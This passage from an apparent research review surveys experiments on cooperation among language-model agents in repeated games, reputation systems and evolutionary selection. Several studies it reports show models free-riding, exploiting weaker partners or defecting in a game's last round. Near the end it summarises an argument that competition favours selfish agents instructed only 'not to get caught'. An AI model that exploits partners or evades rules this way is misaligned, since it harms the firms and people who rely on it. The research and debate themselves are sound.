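Groups of people also did better than groups of GPT-4 agents in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), which tested both on a version of Harvest with six apple trees. In every game, a program picked apples without restraint, and the researchers removed more apples at random moments. They scored each group on how well it preserved apples, trees and equal access through these disruptions, and repeated the test in nine scenarios of increasing difficulty.

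Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups throughout, and did nearly as well without communication as with it. Communication helped the GPT-4 groups a lot, except when disruptions were both frequent and severe. Human groups also had more apples and trees left. The researchers suspect this is because people spared the last apple on a tree, while the AI agents tended to eat it. Human groups still sustained the resource in a longer test under harsher conditions, which the researchers describe only for people.

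People saw the game on a screen, whereas GPT-4 received a written summary of its surroundings, so poor perception may explain some of the gap between them. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, its agents carried lessons from one scenario to the next in a permanent memory, and the groups that could not communicate kept getting worse as conditions became harder.

### Whether norms grow stronger

If agents keep a lake's fish stock from collapsing for twelve months, their norm of cooperation has persisted, but it may not have grown stronger. There is less evidence of norms strengthening. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), language-model agents invested in a common project for ten rounds. They began by investing about 55 percent of what they had, and the share then declined. GPT-4.1's investment started among the highest and fell fastest. When a tenth of the agents were steady cooperators,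 which cooperated regardless of what the others did, the decline stopped. When a fifth were, investment rose from round to round.

*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) reports that reciprocity grew without such a fixed core. Over 25 rounds, its measure of reciprocity between particular partners rose from 2.92 to 3.78, and its measure of general reciprocity from 2.61 to 3.58. The agents were built around a theory that repeated contact creates trust, so the increase may partly reflect their design.

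A stronger test is to remove whatever supports a norm and see whether people or agents still follow it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test like this, run on simple rule-based agents as a check of the simulation. The agents could punish overuse until round 15, when the researchers switched punishment off, and cooperation then faded. GovSim's agents hardly punish at all, so the equivalent test in its fishery would be to end the group chat after six months of steady catches.

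## Five hundred rounds with the same partner

GovSim's agents shared their lake for at most twelve rounds, and most tests of language models in repeated games last about ten. Two purchasing agents that trade daily would pass ten rounds within two weeks. In *The Memory Curse*, Jiayuan Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues had agents play the same partners for 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each agent could see. In most settings, agents that saw more of the past cooperated less.

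### Four games and up to 80 visible rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models, which anyone can download and run. They ranged in size from Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, to GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion. All the players in a game ran on the same model. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own long-run total and told it that there was a 99 percent chance of another round. They also gave it the moves and points of the most recent rounds, from none to 80 of them. Each agent had to reason in writing before it chose.

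The four games also appear in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models. The table gives the points per player:

| Game | Cooperating means | All cooperate | One defects alone | All defect | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Choosing the cooperative option | 200 | 300 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Public goods game, three players | Paying 1 point into a pool that grows by half and is split equally | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
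| Traveler's dilemma | Claiming 5, the highest amount allowed | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | Choosing the cooperative option | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and 2 points then pass from the higher claimant to the lower one, so claiming 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6. In this version of the trust game, the players move at the same time and only one of the two roles can gain by defecting alone. The table shows the points for that role.

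The last column repeats the earlier calculation for players of Grim. All four thresholds are far below 0.99, so cooperation could be an equilibrium in every game.

### Cooperation with short and long records

With no visible history, agents cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Theory predicts this, because an agent that cannot see past moves cannot reward or punish them. Across the 28 combinations, cooperation averaged 77 percent with two visible rounds and 50 percent with 80.

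Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and report it in 18 combinations. They class the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at 95 percent or above, apart from a brief dip to 90.2 percent in one of them. Eleven of the 18 lost more than half their cooperation when the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, while Mistral-7B in the trust game lost only 3 percentage points.

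| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

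GPT-OSS-120B was immune in one game, but its cooperation collapsed in another. Each figure averages only three runs, and some runs differed widely. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-4-Scout's results in the public goods game had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

Five of the ten immune combinations are in the prisoner's dilemma, where those models almost never defected once they could see a single past round. We therefore can't tell from these games how the models would react to a defection. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game provides better evidence of resilience. Its agents contributed 97 to 99 percent of the time, so they saw some defections, and their groups recovered. After one defection, an agent reasoned that contributing again could signal that cooperation was still possible.

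Liu and colleagues also report average points per round in two ways, which helps show when cooperation fell. One average counts all rounds equally. The other counts each round 1 percent less than the round before, which gives the first 100 rounds about 64 percent of the weight. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, the early-weighted average was higher for all seven models, though only barely for two. GPT-OSS-120B earned 6.00 points by the early-weighted average and 4.75 by the plain one. With two visible rounds, the two averages never differed by more than 0.3 points. Most models therefore earned less as the game went on when they had a long record, while earnings stayed roughly steady when the record was short.

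One of the collapses was less severe than the cooperation rate suggests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from 88.9 to 8.0 percent cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, but only a claim of 5 counts as cooperative, and its agents had mostly settled on claims of 4. They still averaged 3.97 points a round with 80 visible rounds, down from 4.85 with two, while mutual defection would have earned them 2.

### Why a long record hurts

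In Liu and colleagues' explanation, one agent defects by chance, its partner retaliates, and both moves stay in the prompt for up to 80 rounds. As defections accumulate, the model increasingly continues the pattern it sees. In the trust game, a Gemma-3-12B agent with two visible rounds cooperated after a defection to break the cycle. An agent on the same model with 80 visible rounds noted in round 256 that its partner kept defecting and saw no reason to change course. Generous tit for tat avoids such cycles by forgiving some defections at random, but these prompts did not require the agents to forgive.

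Some of the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 passages of the agents' reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation" made up 50 percent of the matched terms in immune combinations and 34 percent in the others. As the record grew, cooperative words became rarer, falling by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, but defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" did not become more common.

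These counts cannot show that a loss of foresight caused the defections. The forward-looking list includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation", which an agent that has decided to cooperate is likely to write anyway. Establishing a cause requires an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

**Replacing the record.** In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose in all five models tested:

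| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

The prompt was equally long in the first two columns, so comparing them gives good causal evidence that the content of the record matters. The third column also shows that all five models cooperated more with a long false record of cooperation than with a short true one, though Liu and colleagues do not stress this. Long memory can therefore strengthen cooperation as well as weaken it, depending on what the record contains. For example, if two purchasing agents cooperated well in their first year, a full transcript might help them keep cooperating after a bad week.

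The benefit shrank as real rounds returned. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only about a tenth of the time. In the traveler's dilemma, mixing defections into the invented rounds cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate from 41.8 to 3.1 percent.

Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two. In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, the long-memory agent cooperated 4.2 percent of the time and its partner 32.3 percent. The researchers assigned the memory lengths, which would normally support a causal claim, but some of the gap may come from the players' roles. The short-memory agent was always Player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs.

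The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. In groups of one short-memory agent and two long-memory agents, GPT-OSS-20B's short-memory agent contributed 37.7 percent of the time and its partners 5.0 percent. With Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, short- and long-memory agents contributed at almost the same rate. Llama-4-Scout's mixed groups contributed more than its groups of only short-memory agents.

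Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning about the future from the public goods game, chosen regardless of the move that followed. With 80 visible rounds, fine-tuning raised the model's cooperation from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game, and to at least 95.9 percent in the other three, on which it had not trained.

The fine-tuning clearly caused the increase in cooperation, but foresight may not be the reason. Of the passages that passed the filter for forward-looking reasoning, 98 percent ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues argue that the model was not just copying moves, because cooperation also rose in the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative move has a different label. At some memory lengths, however, between 12 and 25 percent of runs in that game still collapsed into defection. A stronger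 test would train a second model on equally cooperative passages that do not look ahead. The fine-tuned model also played only against copies of itself, so an agent that always defects might be able to exploit it.

### What written reasoning changes

Liu and colleagues also reran the games with a prompt that asked for a move and no explanation, which roughly halved the decline in cooperation. As the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, average cooperation fell from 75 to 60 percent, compared with 77 to 50 percent when agents reasoned in writing.

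With 80 visible rounds, written reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 combinations, raised it in four and made no difference in seven. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 percent of the time with reasoning and 100 percent without it. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

The results without reasoning look odd when models can see three past rounds. Gemma-3-12B contributed 79.2 percent of the time at that memory length and never at any other. Several other models' results also jump there, to values close to their results with reasoning. Mislabelled runs could explain this, but they would not affect the comparison between 2 and 80 rounds.

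The effect of written reasoning is clearer in the prisoner's dilemma. Without it, Gemma-3-12B cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time at every memory length, including zero. With it, the model cooperated 2.7 percent of the time when it could see no past rounds and 100 percent when it could see one or more. When the model reasoned in writing, it behaved strategically, cooperating only when a partner could respond to its moves. Without reasoning, it behaved as if it had a fixed disposition, although it usually defected in the public goods game.

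Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar effect in a game played once. Four players each choose whether to give their points to a common pool, which is doubled and split equally. Each point given returns only half a point to the giver, so a selfish player gives nothing. GPT-4o gave its points in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent of trials when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first.

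This experiment varies how a single model reasons, so it supports a causal claim about that reasoning procedure. But GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Such a step may have pushed the model towards keeping its points.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Each figure is the number of trials out of 100 in which the model gave:

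| Company | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Same model with extended thinking: 93 |

Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Only the Anthropic comparison switches reasoning on and off in one model, and there giving drops by 6 percentage points, the smallest drop of any pair. So reasoning does not always reduce giving by much.

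Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play ten rounds without telling them in advance that the game would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups kept giving at a very high rate and earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups gave about 20 percent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o gave less as the rounds passed and o1 gave more, and the group's overall rate fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

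### Public goods games with sanctions

People often sustain contributions to a common pool by punishing those who do not contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own common pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and split it equally among that group's members.

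In one of the groups, members also received 20 tokens for sanctions. A member could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away from them. If all seven agents joined this group, each earned 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when everyone contributed nothing.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Change over the 15 rounds |
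|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | High and rising |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | High and rising |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | Nearly fixed |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | Falling to zero |

The three models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models. Cooperation in the same game grew, held steady or declined depending on the model. The o1-preview result comes from a single run. The models also differ in more than their reasoning, as do most of Li and Shirado's pairs, so the table cannot establish that reasoning caused the differences in cooperation.

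The groups that cooperated hardly used punishment. People in the original human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while Llama-3.3-70B punished 0.06 times. A reward moves one token from one member to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. But Llama-3.3-70B's groups contained no free riders to punish, because every member was a copy of the same model. The experiment does not show whether these agents would spend tokens to restrain a selfish newcomer running on another model. The game also reshuffled the agents' identifiers every round, so no agent could build a relationship with a particular partner.

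Reasoning models do cooperate well in some settings where helping takes nothing away from the helper. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) counted how many tasks agents completed in such a setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, were among the top cooperators. With more turns, Gemini's total rose from 77 tasks to 262 and DeepSeek's from 76 to 215. More turns also allow more work, so these totals do not prove that the agents became more willing to help. They are evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models uncooperative in general. However, R1 never gave in Li and Shirado's public goods game, where giving left the giver with less.

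### When the agents know the last round

Liu and colleagues' agents always expected another round. When players know which round is the last, defection can spread from that round to earlier ones. People tend to learn this from experience. They cooperate early in a game and defect near the end, and as they play more games, they start defecting earlier.

*SODE* tested whether small open models show the same unravelling. Five agents played one another in prisoner's dilemmas of exactly ten rounds and could see anonymous records of earlier matches. Cooperation often broke down, but the agents did not always follow the human pattern. Some switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and others defected early, seemingly at random. Low cooperation in the last round is therefore weak evidence that these models reasoned backwards from the end.

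Their written reasoning suggests a simpler cause. In separate 30-round games, Qwen3-8B sometimes estimated the chance p that its partner would cooperate in the current round, then compared the expected points for cooperating, 3p, with those for defecting, 4p + 1. Defecting always scores higher because this comparison ignores how the partner will respond in later rounds. A reminder about the long run, which steadied Qwen3-8B's cooperation with a generous partner, also delayed its first defection in the ten-round games.

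Two studies from 2026 tested the end of the game on newer models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play one another and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The prompt gave the number of rounds. In ten-round cooperation games, three patterns stood out:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
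| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Majority cooperation | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | Above 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop indicates that it cooperated strategically while its partner could still respond. But it did not carry the backward reasoning through to earlier rounds, so cooperation did not unravel before the drop.

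Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to the disposition that would keep a purchasing agent honest on the last day of its contract. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not reason backward from the last round when making these choices. The decline in its cooperation from round 1 may not be a response to the approaching end of the game, because some of its partners defected throughout and it may have been responding to them.

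When these two kinds of agent meet, the strategist gains. If both cooperate for nine rounds, earning 3 points each per round, and only the strategist defects in the tenth, it finishes with 32 points and its partner with 27. Each would have had 30 if both had cooperated to the end.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20-round games against scripted partners. They found a similar range of behaviour, from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. In another game, where cooperating is always the player's better choice, these models cooperated almost every time, whereas older models had not. Misunderstanding the payoffs is therefore a less likely explanation for the newer models' defections.

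The end of a game matters only if the agents know when it is coming. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* compared the high cooperation in its games, whose length the agents did not know, with the prediction for a game of known length. The second version corrected this error.

Neither Affonso nor de Melo and colleagues ran games of more than 20 rounds, so their results cannot show whether the memory curse affects newer models over hundreds of rounds. The seven open models that Liu and colleagues tested are much less capable than the best models of 2026, and Affonso's results give little reason to assume that a newer model will behave like its predecessor. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3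 Flash. Updating the model behind a firm's purchasing agent could therefore change how the agent treats a long-standing partner, even if the new model is given the complete record of their dealings.

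## Reputation passed down through ten generations

A record of past dealings helps two agents cooperate only if they meet again, and a purchasing agent will deal with many firms just once. Suppose one of those firms runs short of a part. If the agent sends it some, the agent's own firm loses 1 point and the other firm gains 2. The other firm will never be able to return the favour, so direct reciprocity gives the agent no reason to help. Indirect reciprocity can, because other firms may hear of the help and treat the helper better later. An agent that relies on indirect reciprocity treats others according to how they have treated third parties, which requires some form of reputation.

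### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player an image score that starts at zero, rises by 1 when the player helps someone and falls by 1 when it refuses. Each player has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at or above it. The simulation picked random pairs of donor and recipient from 100 players, and players left offspring in proportion to their points. In one run, every player had a threshold of zero after 166 generations, so they all helped newcomers and anyone else without a negative score.

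Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit to the recipient, and q the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. An agent that refuses to help saves c. When it next needs help itself, the donor knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds b. Refusing therefore costs qb on average, and helping pays when

qb > c.

If help is worth twice what it costs, cooperation can last only if donors know the reputations of more than half the agents they meet. The game must also last long enough for reputations to matter. In a simplified model with only good and bad reputations, Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c), where q is the fraction of reputations donors know, b is the benefit of help and c is its cost. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 3 rounds when donors know every reputation, 5 when they know three-quarters and 11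 when they know 60 percent.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population over time in groups of 20, but only 18 percent in groups of 100.

Even with full information, cooperation did not last. While everyone is helping, agents that help indiscriminately score the same as agents that check reputations. The indiscriminate helpers can therefore spread by neutral drift, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players. With b = 2, c = 1, full information and an average of ten rounds, free-riders can invade once indiscriminate helpers exceed about 39 percent of the population. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection, though cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without indiscriminate helpers.

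### Justified punishment

An image score counts every refusal alike, so an agent loses a point for turning away a known free-rider, just as it would for turning away an honest firm. Since qb exceeds c whoever the recipient is, a selfish agent would do better to help the free-rider and protect its own score.

*A tale of two defectors* shows that when agents sometimes make errors, a rule called standing can sustain indirect reciprocity but image scoring cannot. Under standing, an agent with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help someone with a bad one, so the refusal counts as justified punishment. Theorists have identified eight norms of this kind, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when every reputation is either good or bad.

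These norms require more information than image scoring does. If firm A refused to help firm B, a donor judging A must know B's reputation at the time, which may depend on how B had treated firm C. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* analyses a simpler rule, in which observers ignore how a donor treats a recipient with a bad reputation. Helping a free-rider then uses resources without improving the donor's reputation. Under this rule, agents that check reputations outperform indiscriminate helpers, which die out instead of accumulating.

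### Twelve agents and their successors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether groups of language model agents could develop such norms over generations without being given the rules. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are much older than the leading models of 2026.

Each group had 12 agents running on the same model. Every agent wrote its own strategy and started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could donate any share of what they had to a partner, who received double the amount. Agents alternated between donating and receiving, and never met the same partner twice. They did not know how many rounds there would be.

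A donor saw what share the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share the agent that received that gift had given one round earlier, and the same for one more agent further back. This is enough information for at least a rough form of justified punishment.

After the last round, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents each wrote a strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. All 12 then started again with 10 units each. The experiment ran for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare this process to users replacing agents that do worse than their competitors.

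They measured cooperation by the average resources at the end of each generation. These grow much faster than generosity does, because recipients can pass on what they receive. If every donor gives the same share in every round, the averages are:

| Share given in every round | Average resources after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 45% | 259 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

A few very generous runs can therefore dominate an average. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. On average, Claude's groups grew more generous over the generations, but only three of the five runs succeeded. All five GPT-4o groups became less generous, though the absolute change in resources was tiny. Gemini showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved for a few generations and then collapsed.

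The strategies changed accordingly. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a 40 percent donation, while one in the tenth generation planned 62 percent and smaller donations to recipients that had been stingy. In a pair of GPT-4o examples, the opening donation fell from 20 to 6 percent. Another tenth-generation GPT-4o agent opened with 1 percent and never gave more than 20 percent.

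### Did the first generation decide the outcome?

Claude's five runs had the same rules and prompts, but three succeeded and two failed. First-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may be bound to end in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. If so, whether cooperation grows or decays would depend on small differences at the start.

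The agents' strategies make this plausible. Several first-generation Claude agents planned to give the average of the donations they could see, and a group of such agents would stay near its starting level. Another agent planned to give that average plus 10 percentage points, which would push donations up from round to round. A group's initial mix of strategies could therefore have lasting effects.

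But five runs are too few to establish a threshold. If early generosity had no effect, the two failures would still be the two least generous runs one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two runs out of five. The results also fit a gradual relationship, where each extra point of generosity makes success a little more likely. Locating a threshold between 47 and 50 percent would take many runs that start close to that range.

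The researchers also did not set the first generation's generosity. Groups that gave more may also have had better rules for dealing with free-riders, and those rules may explain the difference in results. An experimenter could test this by fixing the opening donations at various levels and leaving the rest of each strategy unchanged. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten more Claude groups with the same settings, but they plotted only those groups' final resources.

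### Selection or biased newcomers

Generosity can rise over generations because selection favours generous agents, or because newcomers are more generous than the agents they learned from. Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both when they examined each model's best run. In Claude's best run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's. Claude's newcomers also often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's often gave less.

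If the newcomers account for most of the trend, Claude's groups could have become more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random. The trend would then reflect how the model revises advice rather than whether generosity helps agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes propose measuring this bias by placing newcomers in a fixed population, but they did not run that test.

### Shorter records and costly punishment

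In another version, donors saw only the recipient's own last donation. Claude improved less, and Gemini's gains disappeared. From that donation alone, a donor cannot tell whether a recipient that gave little was selfish or was punishing someone else, so the result fits the theory of justified punishment. But agents could also learn more from the longer chain about how generous the group was in general, and they may have used that information.

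Vallinder and Hughes also let donors pay to punish. A donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. The models used this option very differently:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

Gemini's agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and each punishment destroyed resources on both sides. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. The researchers ran the game twice per generation, so five runs contain 7,200 encounters, which makes about four punishments. Four punishments can't have removed many free-riders. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise cooperation, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or the five runs with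 punishment may have started with more cooperation.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes experiments in which players who could also rely on reputation punished much less often and directed their remaining punishment at free-riders.

### Gossip instead of a shared record

Agents in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment received an accurate record of past donations. Competing firms may lack such a record and have to rely on what other firms' agents tell them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight newer models in a similar game. Donors chose whether to help, and each recipient could then post a public message about its donor.

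Without messages, six of the eight models never helped, and the most cooperative, GPT-4o Mini, helped 36 percent of the time. With messages, helping rates ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. Agents gave less and less help to a newcomer that always refused to help. When two free-riders praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else, honest agents on most models still earned more than the free-riders.

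The reasoning models adjusted to the incentives. When they knew how many rounds the game would last, they mostly refused to help, even with gossip, whereas some ordinary chat models kept helping. Zhu and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment because cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of fixed length. That objection has limited force because Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents the length. In Zhu and colleagues' own games, each agent had only four turns as donor, too few to show whether gossip can sustain cooperation over a long period.

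### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* compares reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation, using the four games from the study of long memories. Its six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. Unlike Vallinder and Hughes, the researchers had different models play one another. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

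**Repetition.** The same agents play again and again, with an 80 percent chance of another round, and see the last three rounds.

In the reputation setting, the chance of another round is the same, but partners change every round. Agents see their current partner's last three rounds. In an extended version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

Agents can let a mediator choose for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate to it and defects if only one does. An agent that refuses to delegate then faces a defector, so it does better to delegate.

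Under a contract, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose an agent earns 3 points for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If an agent that defects alone must pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 instead of 3, and its partner gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does.

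The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table gives average points on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of selection.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not simulated |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | Not simulated |
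| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. When the newer models did cooperate, they most often cited their own gain as the reason. Both findings suggest that their cooperation in these games was strategic rather than a stable disposition.

Reputation helped least on average, even though the extended version can in theory support full cooperation. Its effect varied widely between games. With the simpler record, reputation achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain in the trust game and about two-fifths in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 4 percent in the traveler's dilemma. In that game and the public goods game, every model except the two Gemini versions defected at least half the time in the first round, when nobody had a reputation yet.

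The damage persisted in later rounds. Agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so cooperating did little for an agent's reputation. In 58 percent of their decisions under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in their reasoning.

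The agents cooperated slightly less with the extended record, even though it should have allowed justified punishment. The older Claude and Gemini models, by contrast, did better with a longer chain. The two experiments differ in their games, models and presentation, so this does not show that newer models are worse at using such information. *CoopEval* also found that a higher chance of future rounds was associated with less cooperation under reputation, the opposite of what theory predicts. With the simpler record in the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

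### Which models prosper over time

To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models, then let the shares of those that earned more grow and the others shrink over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models were driven out and earnings fell across the population. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population came close to full cooperation. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, for example, the average rose from 3.08 points to the full 5.

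Under these mechanisms, selection removes models that handle cooperation badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". As such models become rarer, the others meet more partners that cooperate reliably. Models that exploit weak partners also lose their advantage. In the public goods game with contracts, the Qwen3 model started as one of the highest earners and finished second from last, much as the Harrington strategy declined in Axelrod's simulation once the strategies it exploited had gone. The two Gemini versions did best overall. Against the final populations under repetition, they scored 0.97 with reasoning and 0.91 without, compared with 0.81 for Claude, 0.79 for GPT-5.2 and less than 0.65 for the other two.

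Like Axelrod's simulation, this one changes only how common each model is, so it could not produce the slow drift towards helping everyone that undermined image scoring. The result of 0.99 therefore shows that cooperation can win among these six models, but not that it would last if a seventh were added.

The researchers could not run the simulation for the reputation games, because it needs a separate score for every combination of models and agents in those games kept changing partners. It is therefore unknown whether selection would also rescue cooperation in those games. Vallinder and Hughes combined reputation with selection, but each of their groups ran on a single model, so no model could spread at another's expense.

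## What spreads when successful agents are copied

When firms copy whichever purchasing agent earns the most, the whole market can become more or less cooperative. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that this kind of competition will favour selfish AI systems.

Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their successors resemble them, and some kinds leave more successors than others. AI agents can meet all three, because companies deploy many different agents, build new versions from old ones and imitate products that sell.

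In this argument, an agent is selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends. Suppose one firm instructs its agent never to break the law, and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. It will probably earn more over time, and firms that copy it will copy the weaker instruction too. Hendrycks also doubted that reciprocity would protect people. AI agents may have reason to return each other's favours, but they have reason to return people's only while people have something useful to offer.

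### Wild and domesticated selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Blind selection and deliberate selection by people can both meet the conditions, but they produce different creatures. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs would breed and excluded the aggressive ones. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

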